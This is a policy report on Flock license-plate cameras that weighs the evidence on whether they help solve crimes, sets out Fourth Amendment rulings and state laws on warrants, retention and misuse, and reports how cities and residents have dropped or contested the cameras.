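These shares probably understate what a finished network could do, because Woodburn was still installing cameras until October. In September and October, Flock contributed to 30 of 445 investigations, or 6.7 percent. But the department's method may overstate Flock's role, because it counted six cases as contributions on the grounds that officers had added a car to a hot list. Woodburn's percentages are not directly comparable with Flock's 20 percent, because they are shares of all investigations rather than of solved cases.

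Some of the 16 arrests were important. One man had run over his ex-girlfriend with his car and evaded the police for six months before a Flock alert led officers to him. After the city switched the cameras off, the department listed several cases where it believed the cameras would have helped, including a homicide in which officers couldn't track the suspect's car.

The cameras can be good value even if only a few cases would have gone unsolved without them. Raleigh, North Carolina, pays about $75,000 a year for its cameras, and the city's *How Does Raleigh Use Flock Cameras?* credits Flock with helping in 244 cleared cases between January 2025 and mid-July 2026. That is less than $500 per case if the police needed Flock for all of them, and almost $5,000 if they needed it for one in ten. Neither figure includes officers' time or the cost of misuse.

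### The 2026 study of car theft

Ian Adams, the University of South Carolina criminologist, and his colleague Scott Mourtgos released a working paper on Flock's cameras in August 2026. They described it in City Journal, a magazine published by the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank. They believe it is the first rigorous evaluation of fixed plate readers. Flock supplied the installation dates but says in its *Independent Study* (2026) that it did not fund the research or influence the results.

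The researchers knew the month in which each of 216 police agencies turned on its first camera. They compared the change in crime in those agencies' jurisdictions with the change over the same period in jurisdictions without the cameras. This accounts for national trends that affected both groups, such as the surge in car theft after 2019.

Car thefts fell by about 11 percent relative to the comparison agencies, and the number that police solved rose by about 16 percent. At the 2023 national rate, a city with 1,000 car thefts a year would solve 82 of them. If the cameras caused both changes, that city would instead have about 890 thefts and solve about 95. Most of the benefit would come from the roughly 110 thefts prevented, and nearly 800 thefts would still go unsolved.

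But the cameras may not account for all of the improvement. The rise in solved thefts began in the months before the first camera went live, and Adams and Mourtgos note that departments often buy cameras as part of a broader push against car theft. That push might also have reduced thefts. The researchers point out that other property crimes did not fall as much, which makes a citywide drop in crime an unlikely explanation. But a campaign aimed only at car thieves could still explain the drop in thefts, since it would probably have had little effect on burglary or shoplifting.

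Flock adds that thefts fell most where they had been most common. The cameras may work best in those places. Or some cities may have bought cameras when thefts were unusually high and would have fallen anyway.

The share of stolen cars that police recovered did not measurably rise, though the typical recovered car was found about six hours sooner. Flock describes the paper as consistent with its own survey, in which 42 percent of agencies reported that Flock was involved in recovering at least half of their stolen vehicles. Both findings could be true, because police may use Flock to find cars that would have been recovered anyway. Owners find many stolen cars themselves, and others turn up abandoned or crashed. Together, the findings are the best available evidence that counting assists can greatly exaggerate the cameras' benefit.

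The paper did not examine violent crime, according to Reason Foundation's *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process*, a critical review of the research.

### Other studies

Adams and Mourtgos consider two randomized trials the strongest earlier studies, but both are more than a decade old. They tested readers mounted on patrol cars, so they provide little evidence about cameras that watch a road day and night. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website, rates plate readers "Ineffective" at reducing crime based on those two trials. In Northern Virginia in 2010, researchers randomly assigned 15 of 30 car-theft hot spots to patrols with plate readers and found no significant difference in crime over the next 30 days. In Mesa, Arizona, in 2008 and 2009, researchers compared patrols using plate readers with patrols that checked plates by hand. The readers led to more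 arrests and more recovered cars, but thefts did not fall.

*The Impacts of Large-Scale License Plate Reader Deployment on Criminal Investigations* (Koper and Lum, 2019) examines a city with nearly 100 fixed readers, which the Reason Foundation identifies as Charlotte, North Carolina. Police there got better at solving car thefts and robberies in the areas with the most cameras. But after accounting for differences between cases, the researchers could no longer distinguish the improvement from chance.

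A 2025 study of Atlantic City, New Jersey, which used a different company's cameras, found that car thefts fell after the city expanded its network. The city had started another anti-crime program the same month, so the researchers couldn't separate the two effects. One of them wrote in City Journal that the cameras had worked for only 61 percent of the hours they should have, and that police had documented just 72 traffic stops after alerts in two years. He argued that departments could get much more out of the technology. If he is right, buying cameras does little to help unless someone maintains them and officers are free to respond to alerts.

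Atlanta is one of the most heavily monitored cities in the country. Its police could directly view video from 3,300 cameras in late 2021 and 28,626 in July 2026, and the city also has Flock's plate readers. Atlanta Community Press Collective's *Flock, Ring and Atlanta’s network of more than 28,000 integrated cameras* (2026) found that the share of crimes solved barely changed for most offenses between 2021 and 2025, going from 9.9 to 10.2 percent for car theft and from 25.5 to 25.4 percent for robbery. There is no comparison city to show whether the rates would have fallen without the cameras, but the figures make a large improvement unlikely.

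Langley wrote in February 2026 that one Atlanta detective had solved 35 homicides in 2025 using Flock. In the FBI's data, the city's homicide clearance rate for 2025 was 48 percent, the lowest in the five years, although the police chief had announced 77.55 percent. The detective may well have used Flock in all 35 cases, but they might have been solved without it.

### How a department could test the benefit

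A police department could compare similar cases with and without Flock. Suppose a large department investigates 1,400 minor thefts and hit-and-runs a year in which a witness saw a car but not its full plate. A computer could randomly pick 700 in which detectives may search Flock, and they would investigate the other 700 without it. The department would leave out violent crimes and missing-person cases, because withholding Flock in those cases could get someone hurt.

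If detectives solve 105 cases with Flock and would have solved 70 without it, the benefit is 35 extra solved cases. If they report that Flock assisted in 60 of the 105, about 25 of those would have been solved anyway, and the number of assists overstates the benefit by about 70 percent.

With groups of this size, the true benefit could still plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 60 cases. A town like Woodburn would have to pool its cases with other departments to learn anything. The test also couldn't show whether the cameras deter crime. To measure that, a city could install cameras in neighborhoods in random order and compare crime rates in those that have them with rates in those still waiting.

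### What police would lose with shorter retention

In July 2026 Langley suggested that a 14-day retention period could leave 300,000 more victims without justice. That is 30 percent of the million investigations Flock had supported, so he was treating each one as a crime that police had solved because of Flock.

In August he gave a more useful figure, that police run over 90 percent of searches without a full plate within a week. It suggests that seven-day retention would affect fewer than a tenth of such searches, but it doesn't show how many more cases would go unsolved. The later searches might mostly find nothing, or they might be part of the hardest investigations, such as a murder in which a witness comes forward after three weeks. An officer who searches the day after a crime may also want older records, for example to see whether a suspect's car had been in the neighborhood before.

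The figure also leaves out searches by full plate, which are common. Statewide and national lookups, which require a full plate, made up 38 percent of Woodburn officers' own searches. They made up about 82 percent of the 3.3 million searches that covered Woodburn's network in 2025, but that overstates their share because a national lookup appears in every participating agency's log, while a narrower search appears in only a few.

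The Brown case shows how much the length of the retention limit can matter. Plate readers recorded the Nissan near the campus from December 1 until at least the morning of December 12, according to *Affidavit in Support of an Application for Criminal Complaint* (Ferrara, 2025). Investigators learned of the car on December 17. With seven-day retention, they would have lost most of those records but could still have found the December 12 sighting. If the tip had reached them three days later, they would have lost that sighting too. The 48-hour limit that the ACLU recommends would have erased it before John posted on Reddit. Evidence Mode might not have helped, because detectives can't select a car's records to preserve until they know which car they want.

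Shorter retention would hinder police least in car theft cases, where the evidence for the cameras is strongest, because the hot-list alerts that flag stolen cars don't depend on how long the system keeps records. An alert led to the arrest of the man in Woodburn after he had been on the run for six months, far longer than either retention period.

For other crimes, departments could measure how much deleting records sooner would hinder investigations by noting, in each case that Flock helped to solve, how old the decisive sighting was when police found it. If almost all of those sightings were less than a week old, police would lose little by deleting records after a week.

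## Should police need a warrant, and what does the law now require?

In most states, police can search stored plate records without a warrant, and no federal statute governs how police use those records. Most courts have accepted these searches. But in October 2026, a federal judge in Oklahoma ruled that a deputy had violated the Constitution by pulling up a month of a driver's movements without a warrant. A warrant requirement would probably stop most officers from stalking people with the cameras, as long as the software enforced it, but it would also end many of the quick searches that police find useful.

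### From one plate to a month of movements

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bans unreasonable searches. Police looking for evidence of a crime generally need a warrant for anything that counts as a search under the amendment. A judge may issue one only if there is probable cause, meaning a fair probability that police will find such evidence. The dispute over Flock is about whether looking up where its cameras have recorded a car counts as a search. Since 1967 the test has been whether police intrude on an expectation of privacy that society considers reasonable.

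A plate alone doesn't meet that test, because drivers have to display it to everyone on the road. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), a case about phone records, reviews the main rulings on tracking. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), police used a radio beeper to help follow a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin. The Court ruled that this was not a Fourth Amendment search, because anyone could have watched the car on public roads.

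A long record of one car's movements may be different. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police used a GPS device to track a suspect's car for four weeks. The Court ruled against them because they had trespassed on the car to attach the device, but five justices also concluded that such tracking invaded the driver's privacy, even on public roads. Following someone for weeks used to take so many officers that police rarely did it, so people could reasonably expect not to be followed for that long.

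*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) extended this reasoning to phones. Police investigating store robberies had obtained a suspect's location records from his wireless carriers, which had logged his phone's location an average of 101 times a day. The Court held that getting seven days of these records was a Fourth Amendment search, because people reasonably expect privacy in "the whole of their physical movements." It was also concerned that the records covered everyone, not just suspects, and let police look back in time, both of which are also true of plate-reader records.

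### Baltimore's surveillance planes

In 2021 the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia, Maryland and three other states, applied *Carpenter* to a program in Baltimore. Planes photographed about 90 percent of the city, and the police could use the images for 45 days. Each person appeared only as a dot, and the planes didn't fly at night, so police couldn't simply follow someone from one day to the next.

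The court held that using the images was still a Fourth Amendment search because police could combine them with other information, such as where a dot started and ended the day, to identify the person and learn their habits. This helps Flock's opponents because the court accepted that a record with gaps can still reveal a great deal. But the planes could follow a person across the city for hours, whereas a plate camera records a car only as it drives past.

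### What the Supreme Court's 2026 phone ruling changed

In *Chatrie*, police investigating a credit union robbery in Midlothian, Virginia, used a geofence warrant, which made Google identify phones that had been near the building at the time. Google first gave them anonymous data on 19 users and eventually named three, including Okello Chatrie. The government argued that police didn't need a warrant for only two hours of location data.

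The Court disagreed on June 29, 2026. It reasoned that even two hours can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or an abortion clinic, and that police had picked those hours from a database of everything Google had recorded. It did not decide whether the warrant was valid.

Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* describes the decision as a modest extension of *Carpenter* that removed its time limit. The Court's attention to the whole database may be more useful to opponents of plate readers. Michael Soyfer of the Institute for Justice argued in The Record's *License plate cameras may be next target* that the justices had considered what the technology could do, not just what police did with it. By that reasoning, it matters little that an officer views only two sightings in Flock, because he could have looked up any driver.

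Goldsticker (2026), Flock's vice president for litigation, draws the opposite conclusion in *What the Supreme Court's Chatrie Decision Means for ALPR Technology*. Goldsticker says the ruling reinforces the legality of plate readers because the Court distinguished Google's records, which tracked people's movements into homes and doctors' offices, from surveillance "confined to public roads."

He is right about the difference but reads too much into the passage. The Court was explaining why *Knotts* didn't help the government, not ruling that police may track cars freely on public roads. In the same opinion, it repeated that GPS tracking of a car can invade privacy even in public.

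Searches of plate-reader records could still be harder to challenge than searches of phone records. Google's users consult their location history as a kind of diary, while drivers can't see their Flock records. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who cast the sixth vote for Chatrie, asked whether the records were Chatrie's own "papers" or "effects." A driver would have trouble claiming that about a photograph taken by a police camera, so a challenge to Flock might need the votes of all five other justices who sided with Chatrie.

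Under *Chatrie*, how many hours or days of data police look at matters much less once a technology is intrusive enough to be covered. The decision doesn't settle whether roadside cameras are that intrusive.

### Two judges, opposite answers

In May 2026 Freddie Alaniz, a sheriff's deputy in Tulsa County, Oklahoma, saw Melisa Kyle change lanes without signaling. Her car had a California plate, so he looked it up in Flock's national database and found about 50 sightings in several states over a month. He pulled her over, questioned her about her travels, searched the car and found a large amount of methamphetamine.

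Judge Sara Hill threw out the evidence on October 1. According to *Oklahoma judge’s Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court’s digital evidence* (Smalley, 2026), she cited *Chatrie* repeatedly and answered the public-road argument by noting that phones also move through places where anyone can see their owners. She accepted that Flock's records are less detailed than a phone's, but considered them unconstitutional because police could passively record everyone's whereabouts over a long period and use the information whenever they liked.

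In late November an Alabama judge, Bill Lewis, reached the opposite conclusion in the case of a man accused of taking a minor across state lines for sex. Sanders (2026), in *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*, reports that Lewis found Hill's reasoning unpersuasive. Lewis called a Flock record a "snapshot" and said he could not "speculate about what the future may hold for Flock's capabilities."

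The main rulings compare as follows:

| Case | Technology | Records at issue | Fourth Amendment search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Knotts*, 1983 | Radio beeper | One trip | No |
| *Jones*, 2012 | GPS device on a car | Four weeks, near-continuous | Yes, because of the trespass |
| *Carpenter*, 2018 | Wireless carriers' records | Seven days, about 101 points a day | Yes |
| Baltimore, 2021 | Aerial photographs | Up to 45 days, daytime only | Yes |
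| Norfolk, January 2026 | Flock cameras | Four months, about three or four sightings a day | No; under appeal |
| *Chatrie*, June 2026 | Google's phone records | Two hours, a point every two minutes or so | Yes |
| Oklahoma, October 2026 | Flock cameras | One month, fewer than two sightings a day | Yes |
| Alabama, November 2026 | Flock cameras | Not reported | No |

Kyle won and the Norfolk plaintiffs lost, even though her car appeared less often in the records than theirs did, so the number of sightings can't explain the different outcomes. The Norfolk judge asked how much of a person's movements the cameras actually captured, while Hill gave more weight to the ability of police to look up any driver at any time.

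Orin Kerr, a Stanford law professor, argues in Stanford Law School's *Flock Cameras Divide the Courts* (2026) that judges can coherently rule only that using the cameras is always a Fourth Amendment search, or that it never is on public roads. If the answer depended on how many cameras a town has, he says, police would stay just below the limit.

Hill's ruling doesn't bind other judges, and most earlier rulings favor the police. Flock Safety's *Automated License Plate Readers and the Fourth Amendment* (2025), a white paper updated in August 2026, counted only one contrary decision, *Commonwealth v. Bell*, and noted that it was later rejected. Tokson (2026) was more optimistic about the challenges, writing in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use* that recent federal and state cases indicate the cameras are unconstitutional, but he published that two weeks before the Alabama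 ruling.

More court decisions are coming. In September, a federal appeals court in Chicago was preparing to consider Illinois's plate readers (Bilyk, 2026, *Chicago appeals court to weigh in*). In October, a man convicted over armed robberies in North Texas appealed on the grounds that police had used Flock to track him (Jones, 2026, *Convicted NTX burglar argues Flock camera use violated constitutional rights*).

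### The Norfolk and San Jose lawsuits

Most challenges come from criminal defendants who want to exclude evidence, but the Institute for Justice represents ordinary drivers who want courts to stop the warrantless use of the cameras.

Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington sued the city of Norfolk and its police chief over the camera program. In *Schmidt v Norfolk* (2026), decided on January 27, the judge considered whether they had the right to sue and whether the program was constitutional, and ruled for the city without a trial. He concluded that because the cameras record cars only at fixed points, they don't capture the whole of a person's movements, which is what *Carpenter* protects.

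The residents appealed to the Fourth Circuit, where the institute filed its opening brief in April. Policing Project's *Amicus Brief in Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026), from a group at New York University's law school, urges the court to consider the technology's "sprawling surveillance capabilities." A brief described in ACLU's *Schmidt v. Norfolk* (2026) emphasizes that police combine the sightings in large, interconnected databases. Norfolk's nearly 200 cameras stand in 75 clusters, according to Bondank-Harmon, Skorup and Cavedon's *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026), a summary of a brief by the libertarian Cato Institute. That detail may help the city, because it means the cameras watch far fewer places than their number suggests.

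The appeal was still pending in October. The Fourth Circuit must follow its own Baltimore decision unless it finds a good reason to treat this case as different. It must also take account of *Chatrie*, which came five months after the Norfolk judge's ruling. The Fourth Circuit's ruling on the appeal will bind federal trial courts in five states.

Three residents of San Jose, California, filed a class action in April 2026, and it was still active in mid-August. City records cited in IBTimes UK's *Police Surveillance Abuse Exposed as Officers Face Allegations* show an average of 15,000 searches a day in the second half of 2025, none of which required a warrant or a supervisor's approval. That figure probably includes searches by other agencies. An appeal would go to the Ninth Circuit. If that court and the Fourth Circuit disagreed, the Supreme Court would be more likely to take up the question.

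### Which misuse a warrant would prevent

Soyfer argues that stalking is predictable when every officer can look up people's movements without a warrant. To get a warrant, an officer would have to swear to a judge that a car's history was likely to contain evidence of a crime. An officer who wants to know where his ex-wife slept last night has no grounds for saying that. He could lie, but doing so in a sworn statement is riskier than copying a burglary's case number into Flock. He would also need new warrants to keep watching her, so hundreds of searches would be almost impossible.

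A warrant rule would also bind a police chief who reviews his own searches. It could have prevented the search in Johnson County, Texas, for a woman who'd had an abortion. Since state law didn't allow charges against her, deputies would have struggled to show probable cause that she had committed a crime. They might still have searched without a warrant by claiming an emergency.

But a court ruling that requires warrants would not by itself block any searches. When police violate the Fourth Amendment, the usual remedy in a criminal case is to exclude the evidence, and an officer who uses the cameras to stalk someone isn't collecting evidence for a trial. He could ignore the warrant rule just as he ignores his department's policy. To stop him, the software would have to refuse any search without a valid warrant number, ideally after checking the number with the court.

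A warrant requirement for plate searches would also do little to prevent misuse of other police databases. The Florida deputy accused of adding a young actress to a watch list allegedly looked her up in the state's driver database too.

### Would it cover alerts?

The Institute for Justice wants police to get a warrant before they search plate-reader databases. That requirement may not cover hot lists, because an officer who adds a plate to one and waits for an alert never searches the stored records. The Florida deputy, Lamar Roman, allegedly listed the actress's plate after meeting her on a television set on February 3, 2026. Sixteen days later, he received an alert showing where she was. A warrant rule limited to searches of past records might not have protected her.

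The constitutional argument for requiring a warrant is weaker for a single alert than for a month of sightings, because a single alert reveals only one location. But repeated alerts about the same car amount to tracking, and resemble the GPS device in *Jones*. A legislature could require a warrant to add a plate to a custom hot list, while exempting stolen cars and the cars of people a judge has already ordered arrested. Police would still need a quick way to list the car of a kidnapper or someone violating a protective order.

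### Emergencies and delay

Police can conduct a Fourth Amendment search without a warrant in a genuine emergency, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Chatrie*. An abducted child or a gunman on the loose would normally qualify. To discourage false claims of an emergency, a law could require officers to justify the search to a judge within 48 hours, as federal law does for emergency wiretaps.

Delay is a more serious objection in ordinary investigations. Christian Quinn, a former police commander in Fairfax County, Virginia, who now advises agencies and technology vendors, told The Washington Post that strict limits could "chill the use of them altogether." How much work warrants would create depends on how police use the cameras. Police in Woodburn, Oregon, used Flock in 354 investigations over about nine months, so one warrant per investigation would mean around nine a week. San Jose could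 not continue its 15,000 searches a day if each one needed a warrant. At ten minutes per warrant, reviewing them would take more than 300 judges working full time.

Police would therefore give up most of these searches, including some that would have helped. A detective often looks up a car because he doesn't yet have enough evidence for a warrant. The deputy in Oklahoma had little reason beyond a California plate to look up Kyle's history, but he found drugs. Whether losing such cases is acceptable depends partly on how many innocent drivers officers look up for equally weak reasons, which nobody has measured.

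A judge would probably have quickly approved the search for a gray Nissan in the Brown University case, but because police were searching by description, the results could have included innocent drivers. Geofence warrants can also include innocent people, and the Fourth Circuit is now considering whether the one in *Chatrie* was too broad. Law360's *Ex-Judge, Law Profs Urge 4th Circ. To Limit Digital Warrants* reports that a former magistrate judge and several law professors have asked the court to find that it was. The court's ruling could affect how narrowly police would have to describe a car to get a warrant.

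One compromise would let officers search the past 24 hours of data without a warrant but require one for anything older. That would preserve many searches made right after a crime. But an officer stalking someone could search every evening and eventually build up a full record of that person's plate scans, so the law would also have to limit repeated searches for the same plate. Courts are reluctant to invent such numerical limits, but legislatures often set them.

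Flock has said that requiring a warrant is neither its job nor within its power. Flock is right that courts and legislatures should decide when police need one. But if its software can require a case code, it could presumably require a warrant number too.

### State laws on misuse

Courts are divided, so state law provides most of the current rules. The Policing Project counts 13 states that require audits and at least eight that criminalize misuse, which suggests that most states have neither rule.

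Georgia's 2018 law makes it a misdemeanor, punishable by up to a year in jail, to obtain or use plate data for any purpose other than law enforcement. Prosecutors don't have to prove that an officer followed or frightened anyone, so they can charge officers over a handful of searches.

Idaho has no such law, which is partly why the sheriff who repeatedly looked up his wife's car never faced charges. Attorney General Raúl Labrador called this a "gap in the law" and said he was working with legislators to close it.

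Some states without a specific law against misuse can prosecute it under broader ones. Kansas, for example, convicted Victor Heiar of computer crime and stalking. Even under a law like Georgia's, a jury might not have convicted the Idaho sheriff. He said he was testing the system's reliability, which jurors could regard as police work. A stricter law could require a documented case or an approved test for each search and punish officers who knowingly search without either.

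Nor does a criminal law necessarily deter officers. Georgia's had been in force for years when Michael Steffman allegedly began tracking Marci Bakely.

### From three minutes to 30 months

States differ in how long they let police keep plate records. New Hampshire requires deletion within three minutes unless the plate triggers an alert or an arrest. Virginia allows 21 days, and Georgia's 2018 law allows 30 months.

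New Hampshire's retention limit makes it nearly impossible to reconstruct where someone has been, though officers can still get alerts about stolen cars. Virginia's limit still allows a stalker with access to the data to see three weeks of a person's movements. Georgia's limit has little practical effect on most Flock customers because it is far longer than the company's default.

Oklahoma law explicitly permits only one use of the cameras, catching uninsured drivers, and police must delete the data afterward, according to Oklahoma City Free Press' *Docs show privacy, oversight concerns for camera system used by OKCPD*. In September 2024 a state court excluded plate-reader evidence because of this law, according to the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Gann Highlights Suppression of License Plate Scanner Evidence by State Court* (2024), but police in the state kept using Flock. Federal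 courts generally don't exclude evidence just because officers broke a state law, so Kyle, whose case was in federal court, needed the constitutional argument.

In August 2026, the Institute for Justice cited a news report that agencies across Virginia were failing to follow the state's plate-reader law.

### Bills in Congress and the states

House Republicans filed at least two bills on the technology in July 2026. According to the news service Stateline (Watford, 2026), one would restrict federal agencies' purchase or use of certain automated surveillance technology, and another would bar state and local police from using federal money to acquire plate readers.

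As described, neither proposal would require a warrant or punish an officer for stalking. The funding ban could slow the spread of cameras, but many towns, such as Hewitt, Texas, pay for them with local or state money. The restriction on federal agencies might not stop ICE from asking a local officer to run a search, unless the bill defines "use" to include such requests.

Neither bill appears to have become law by early December. A bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

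In Pennsylvania, lawmakers from both parties announced in August that they would introduce a bill with rules on access, retention and audits. It would also impose civil penalties for misuse and let victims sue an officer even if the local prosecutor had declined to charge him. A victim's lawyer could then demand the search logs that Bakely lacked. Most state legislatures don't return until early 2027, so few new state laws are likely before then.

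## How have cities and residents responded?

Between January 2025 and October 22, 2026, 284 local governments canceled plate-reader contracts or decided not to renew them, according to an Institute for Justice database (2026). Flock claims to serve 5,000 to 6,000 communities, so these departures amount to about one in 20. More than half of them probably came after The Washington Post's investigation in August 2026. In 2026 polls, more Americans opposed the cameras than supported them, but most of Flock's customers have stayed.

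### How many have left

DeFlock, the volunteer project that maps plate readers, also tracks local decisions about them. By mid-August 2026, it had counted more than 50 agencies or communities that had canceled, suspended or rejected a Flock contract or deactivated their cameras since January, Watford reported. A week later, DeFlock had counted at least 100 cities, according to the NPR report *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (Anderson, 2026). That figure also included contracts with similar companies and may have covered a longer period.

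Secure Justice, an anti-surveillance group in Oakland, California, counted 214 cities and counties that had dropped Flock since 2021. TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026) reported that 90 of them dropped it in August 2026, four times as many as in July. Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker* also includes suspensions, some of which may be temporary.

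| Tracker | Count | Period | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeFlock | More than 50 | January to mid-August 2026 | Canceled, suspended or rejected contracts, and deactivated cameras |
| Secure Justice | 214 | 2021 to late August 2026 | Terminations, suspensions and nonrenewals |
| Institute for Justice | 284 | January 2025 to October 22, 2026 | Cancellations and nonrenewals for any brand, but not pauses or changes of vendor |

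The Institute for Justice's count is the most recent and has the strictest definition, though it lists the city of Newburgh, New York, twice. It also includes Milwaukee County, Wisconsin, which voted only to remove the cameras from its parks.

Flock told reporters in August that it had gained about ten new city partnerships for every nonrenewal in 2026, but it did not say how many customers it had added. Secure Justice had counted 165 departures that year, so at that ratio Flock would have signed up about 1,650 communities in eight months. That would be extraordinary for a company that cut jobs in December because growth had slowed. Flock may have counted fewer departures, perhaps by leaving out early terminations, which make up 21 of the 30 entries that the Institute for Justice dates to October.

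### Why they left

Many local officials cited residents' concerns about privacy. In at least eight of the 30 October cases, a police chief or sheriff made or announced the decision. The chief in Arvada, Colorado, said his department's job "extends beyond public safety to maintaining public trust." In Menasha, Wisconsin, where an officer is accused of tracking his pregnant girlfriend, the council voted 7–1 to stop funding the cameras. The police chief had told the council that he trusted Flock much less because of how it had treated other towns.

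Some communities stopped using Flock because of decisions by their state governments. Texas governor Greg Abbott barred state agencies from paying for Flock cameras on August 28, and Florida banned plate readers from state highways three days later, according to The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (2026). Hewitt, Texas, whose police had used a hot list to protect a domestic violence victim, ended its contract when it lost its state grant.

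The Los Angeles police said in July that they wouldn't renew their contract with Flock because of a dispute over who owned the data, but they were still negotiating with the company in early September.

Each departure also makes the network less useful to the police departments that remain. The mayor of Richmond, Virginia, said in October that the city would let its contract expire because the tool was "less useful" now that other local governments had stopped using it. Neighboring Henrico County ended its contract the same month. Losing 5 percent of communities has little effect on a nationwide search, but losing the next county's cameras would noticeably affect a Richmond detective's work.

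### Tempe ended its contract despite clean audits

Tempe, Arizona, switched off its cameras on August 26, 2026. Its police had used them to help solve crimes, and the city said its monthly audits had found no misuse. Mayor Corey Woods acknowledged that the cameras had helped officers do their jobs but said "the risk of misuse is too great" (Gioino, 2026, *Flock is going from the center of the surveillance debate*).

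The city first tried stricter rules. Earlier that month, it stopped sharing data automatically with other police agencies and opened a public transparency portal. It then gave up an $80,000 contract and said it would not look for another vendor.

Audits that found no misuse may not have reassured residents who objected to searches the police considered proper. An audit meant to catch officers who stalk their exes could easily fail to flag a search like the one EFF found in Tempe's logs, which was apparently for any red vehicle near the time of a No Kings protest.

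Three hours after Tempe's announcement, the more conservative town of Cave Creek also dropped Flock. Its officials concluded that they couldn't guarantee residents' privacy once outside agencies could search the town's data.

### Savannah and Dunwoody kept their cameras

Savannah, Georgia, kept its cameras after firing six police employees over their searches. Its new weekly audits give it a better chance of catching the next offender, but only if the department keeps doing them after the news coverage stops.

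Dunwoody, an Atlanta suburb, renewed its contract with Flock after a different scandal. Flock sales employees had accessed the town's video cameras, including one in a children's gymnastics room, to demonstrate the product to other police departments, according to 404 Media's *City Learns Flock Accessed Cameras in Children's Gymnastics Room*. One resident was at first the only person to raise the issue at council meetings and later one of several dozen, ACPC's *‘Communities are watching’* (2026) reported.

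By contrast, Mountain View, California, voted unanimously in February 2026 to end its contract over unauthorized access to its data, according to Lee's *Cities Are Rethinking Flock Cameras* (2026). Councils facing angry residents and a breach of trust therefore did not all respond the same way.

### Opposition in Flock's home city

In April 2026, more than 50 people protested outside Flock's Atlanta headquarters, according to *Activists swarm Flock HQ in Atlanta with massive “Flock Out” banner* (2026), a statement by Fight for the Future, a digital-rights group that opposes the cameras. By mid-August, hundreds had protested at Flock's annual conference in the city. On August 17, Mayor Andre Dickens, a Democrat, ordered a 30-day review of how the city uses the cameras. The Record linked his decision to recent cases of police misuse, including those involving the eight DeKalb County employees.

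A coalition went to City Hall the next day to demand that Atlanta get rid of Flock. The coalition claimed that the city's network had grown to more than 28,600 cameras, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Atlanta activists push back against expanding Flock camera network*. But that number counts the cameras whose video the police can view directly, and the whole metropolitan area reportedly has only about 5,000 plate readers.

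One man passes 22 license-plate cameras on his six-mile drive home from work near Atlanta, according to *Flock was founded in Atlanta*, a November 1 CNN report on the growing opposition (Rose and Hurley, 2026).

Few governments in Georgia have left Flock, though. The state accounts for almost a third of the entries in the Institute for Justice's misuse database but only one of its 30 cancellations in October. That one was Madison County, where the sheriff's office said the costs outweighed the benefits. In Gwinnett County, which has 1,100 cameras, many residents asked commissioners in July to drop Flock, but the commissioners took no action, according to an opinion column in the AJC (2026).

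### Why cities put garbage bags over cameras

Flock leases its cameras, so a city that cancels usually has to wait for the company to collect them. Until then, officials may not know whether the cameras are still recording. Dayton, Ohio, covered its cameras with black trash bags, partly because the police were unsure whether the cameras were active and the city didn't know if it could take them down. Techdirt's *Because Flock Can’t Be Trusted, Cities Are Covering Cameras With Garbage Bags* (2026) pointed out that even if a department loses its log-ins, other agencies might still be able to search its cameras.

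Evanston, Illinois, ordered Flock to shut down its cameras in August 2025 and gave 30 days' notice that it was ending the contract. Flock removed 15 of the 18 fixed cameras but then reinstalled them all, apparently without permission, and the city sent a cease-and-desist order. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, officials removed 16 cameras that October, and Flock technicians installed two more in November. The City of Cambridge (2025) blamed a work order that should have been canceled, which suggests carelessness more than defiance, but still terminated the contract for a "material breach."

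Contracts haven't always settled who removes the cameras or when. Notice periods vary, with Midland, Texas, giving 60 days, and 404 Media found that cities were unsure what their contracts required. Feder (2026), in *My City Canceled Flock's Contract*, reported that the police chief in Plymouth, Minnesota, unplugged the cameras after Flock had gone a month without giving a removal date. Feder, the car writer whom Plymouth police had detained over a misread plate, has a personal stake in the story. But Hughes (2026), in *Flock Won't Take No For An Answer*, described other police departments unplugging or removing cameras themselves after Flock ignored their requests.

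Some towns cover their cameras with bags before making a final decision. Sheboygan, Wisconsin, and Bastrop, Texas, did so about a week before voting to let their contracts expire. A bag is cheap, and anyone driving past can see that the camera is blocked, whereas residents have to trust that a camera switched off by software is really off. A better contract would set a removal deadline and let the city take the cameras down if Flock missed it.

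### How residents organize

DeFlock's map shows residents where the cameras are, which is often how they learn that their town has any. ACPC's *Flock Safety* (2025) reported that Flock sent the site's operators a cease-and-desist letter in 2025. The project continued, and local groups across the country now use similar names. DeFlock The USA's *When the Flock CEO Speaks, Who's Really Listening?* (2026) advises people to check the map, request public records and speak at council meetings.

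The map gives residents a reason to request the search logs, which give them something specific to show the council. In Joplin, Missouri, volunteers used such logs to find the searches that exposed an officer's misuse.

DeFlock's organizers said more than 25,000 people had registered for events during a national week of action in August. Brady O'Rourke, a resident of Crystal, Minnesota, protested a few times a week by holding up a sign in front of a Flock camera. "I don't want to pay to be surveilled," he told Anderson. In September the Crystal police announced that they would end all involvement with Flock.

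Langley told NPR that people should take any concerns to their city council. The cancellations suggest that many already had. Other opponents have illegally covered or destroyed cameras.

### A cause for both the left and the right

On the day Tempe and Cave Creek dropped Flock, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened his investigation of the company. Hours later, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, promised legislation against it. Jay Stanley of the ACLU told Anderson that opposition was coming from the left, centrists and both mainstream and MAGA Republicans, and that he had seen nothing like it in more than 20 years as a privacy advocate.

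Among the cameras' opponents, progressive groups emphasize immigration enforcement and abortion, while conservatives tend to object to the government tracking law-abiding people. Florida governor Ron DeSantis, a Republican, said a drive to Buc-ee's, a chain of large gas stations, was "none of the government's damn business." Both concerns involve the same database, so people who disagree about deportation can still vote to remove the cameras.

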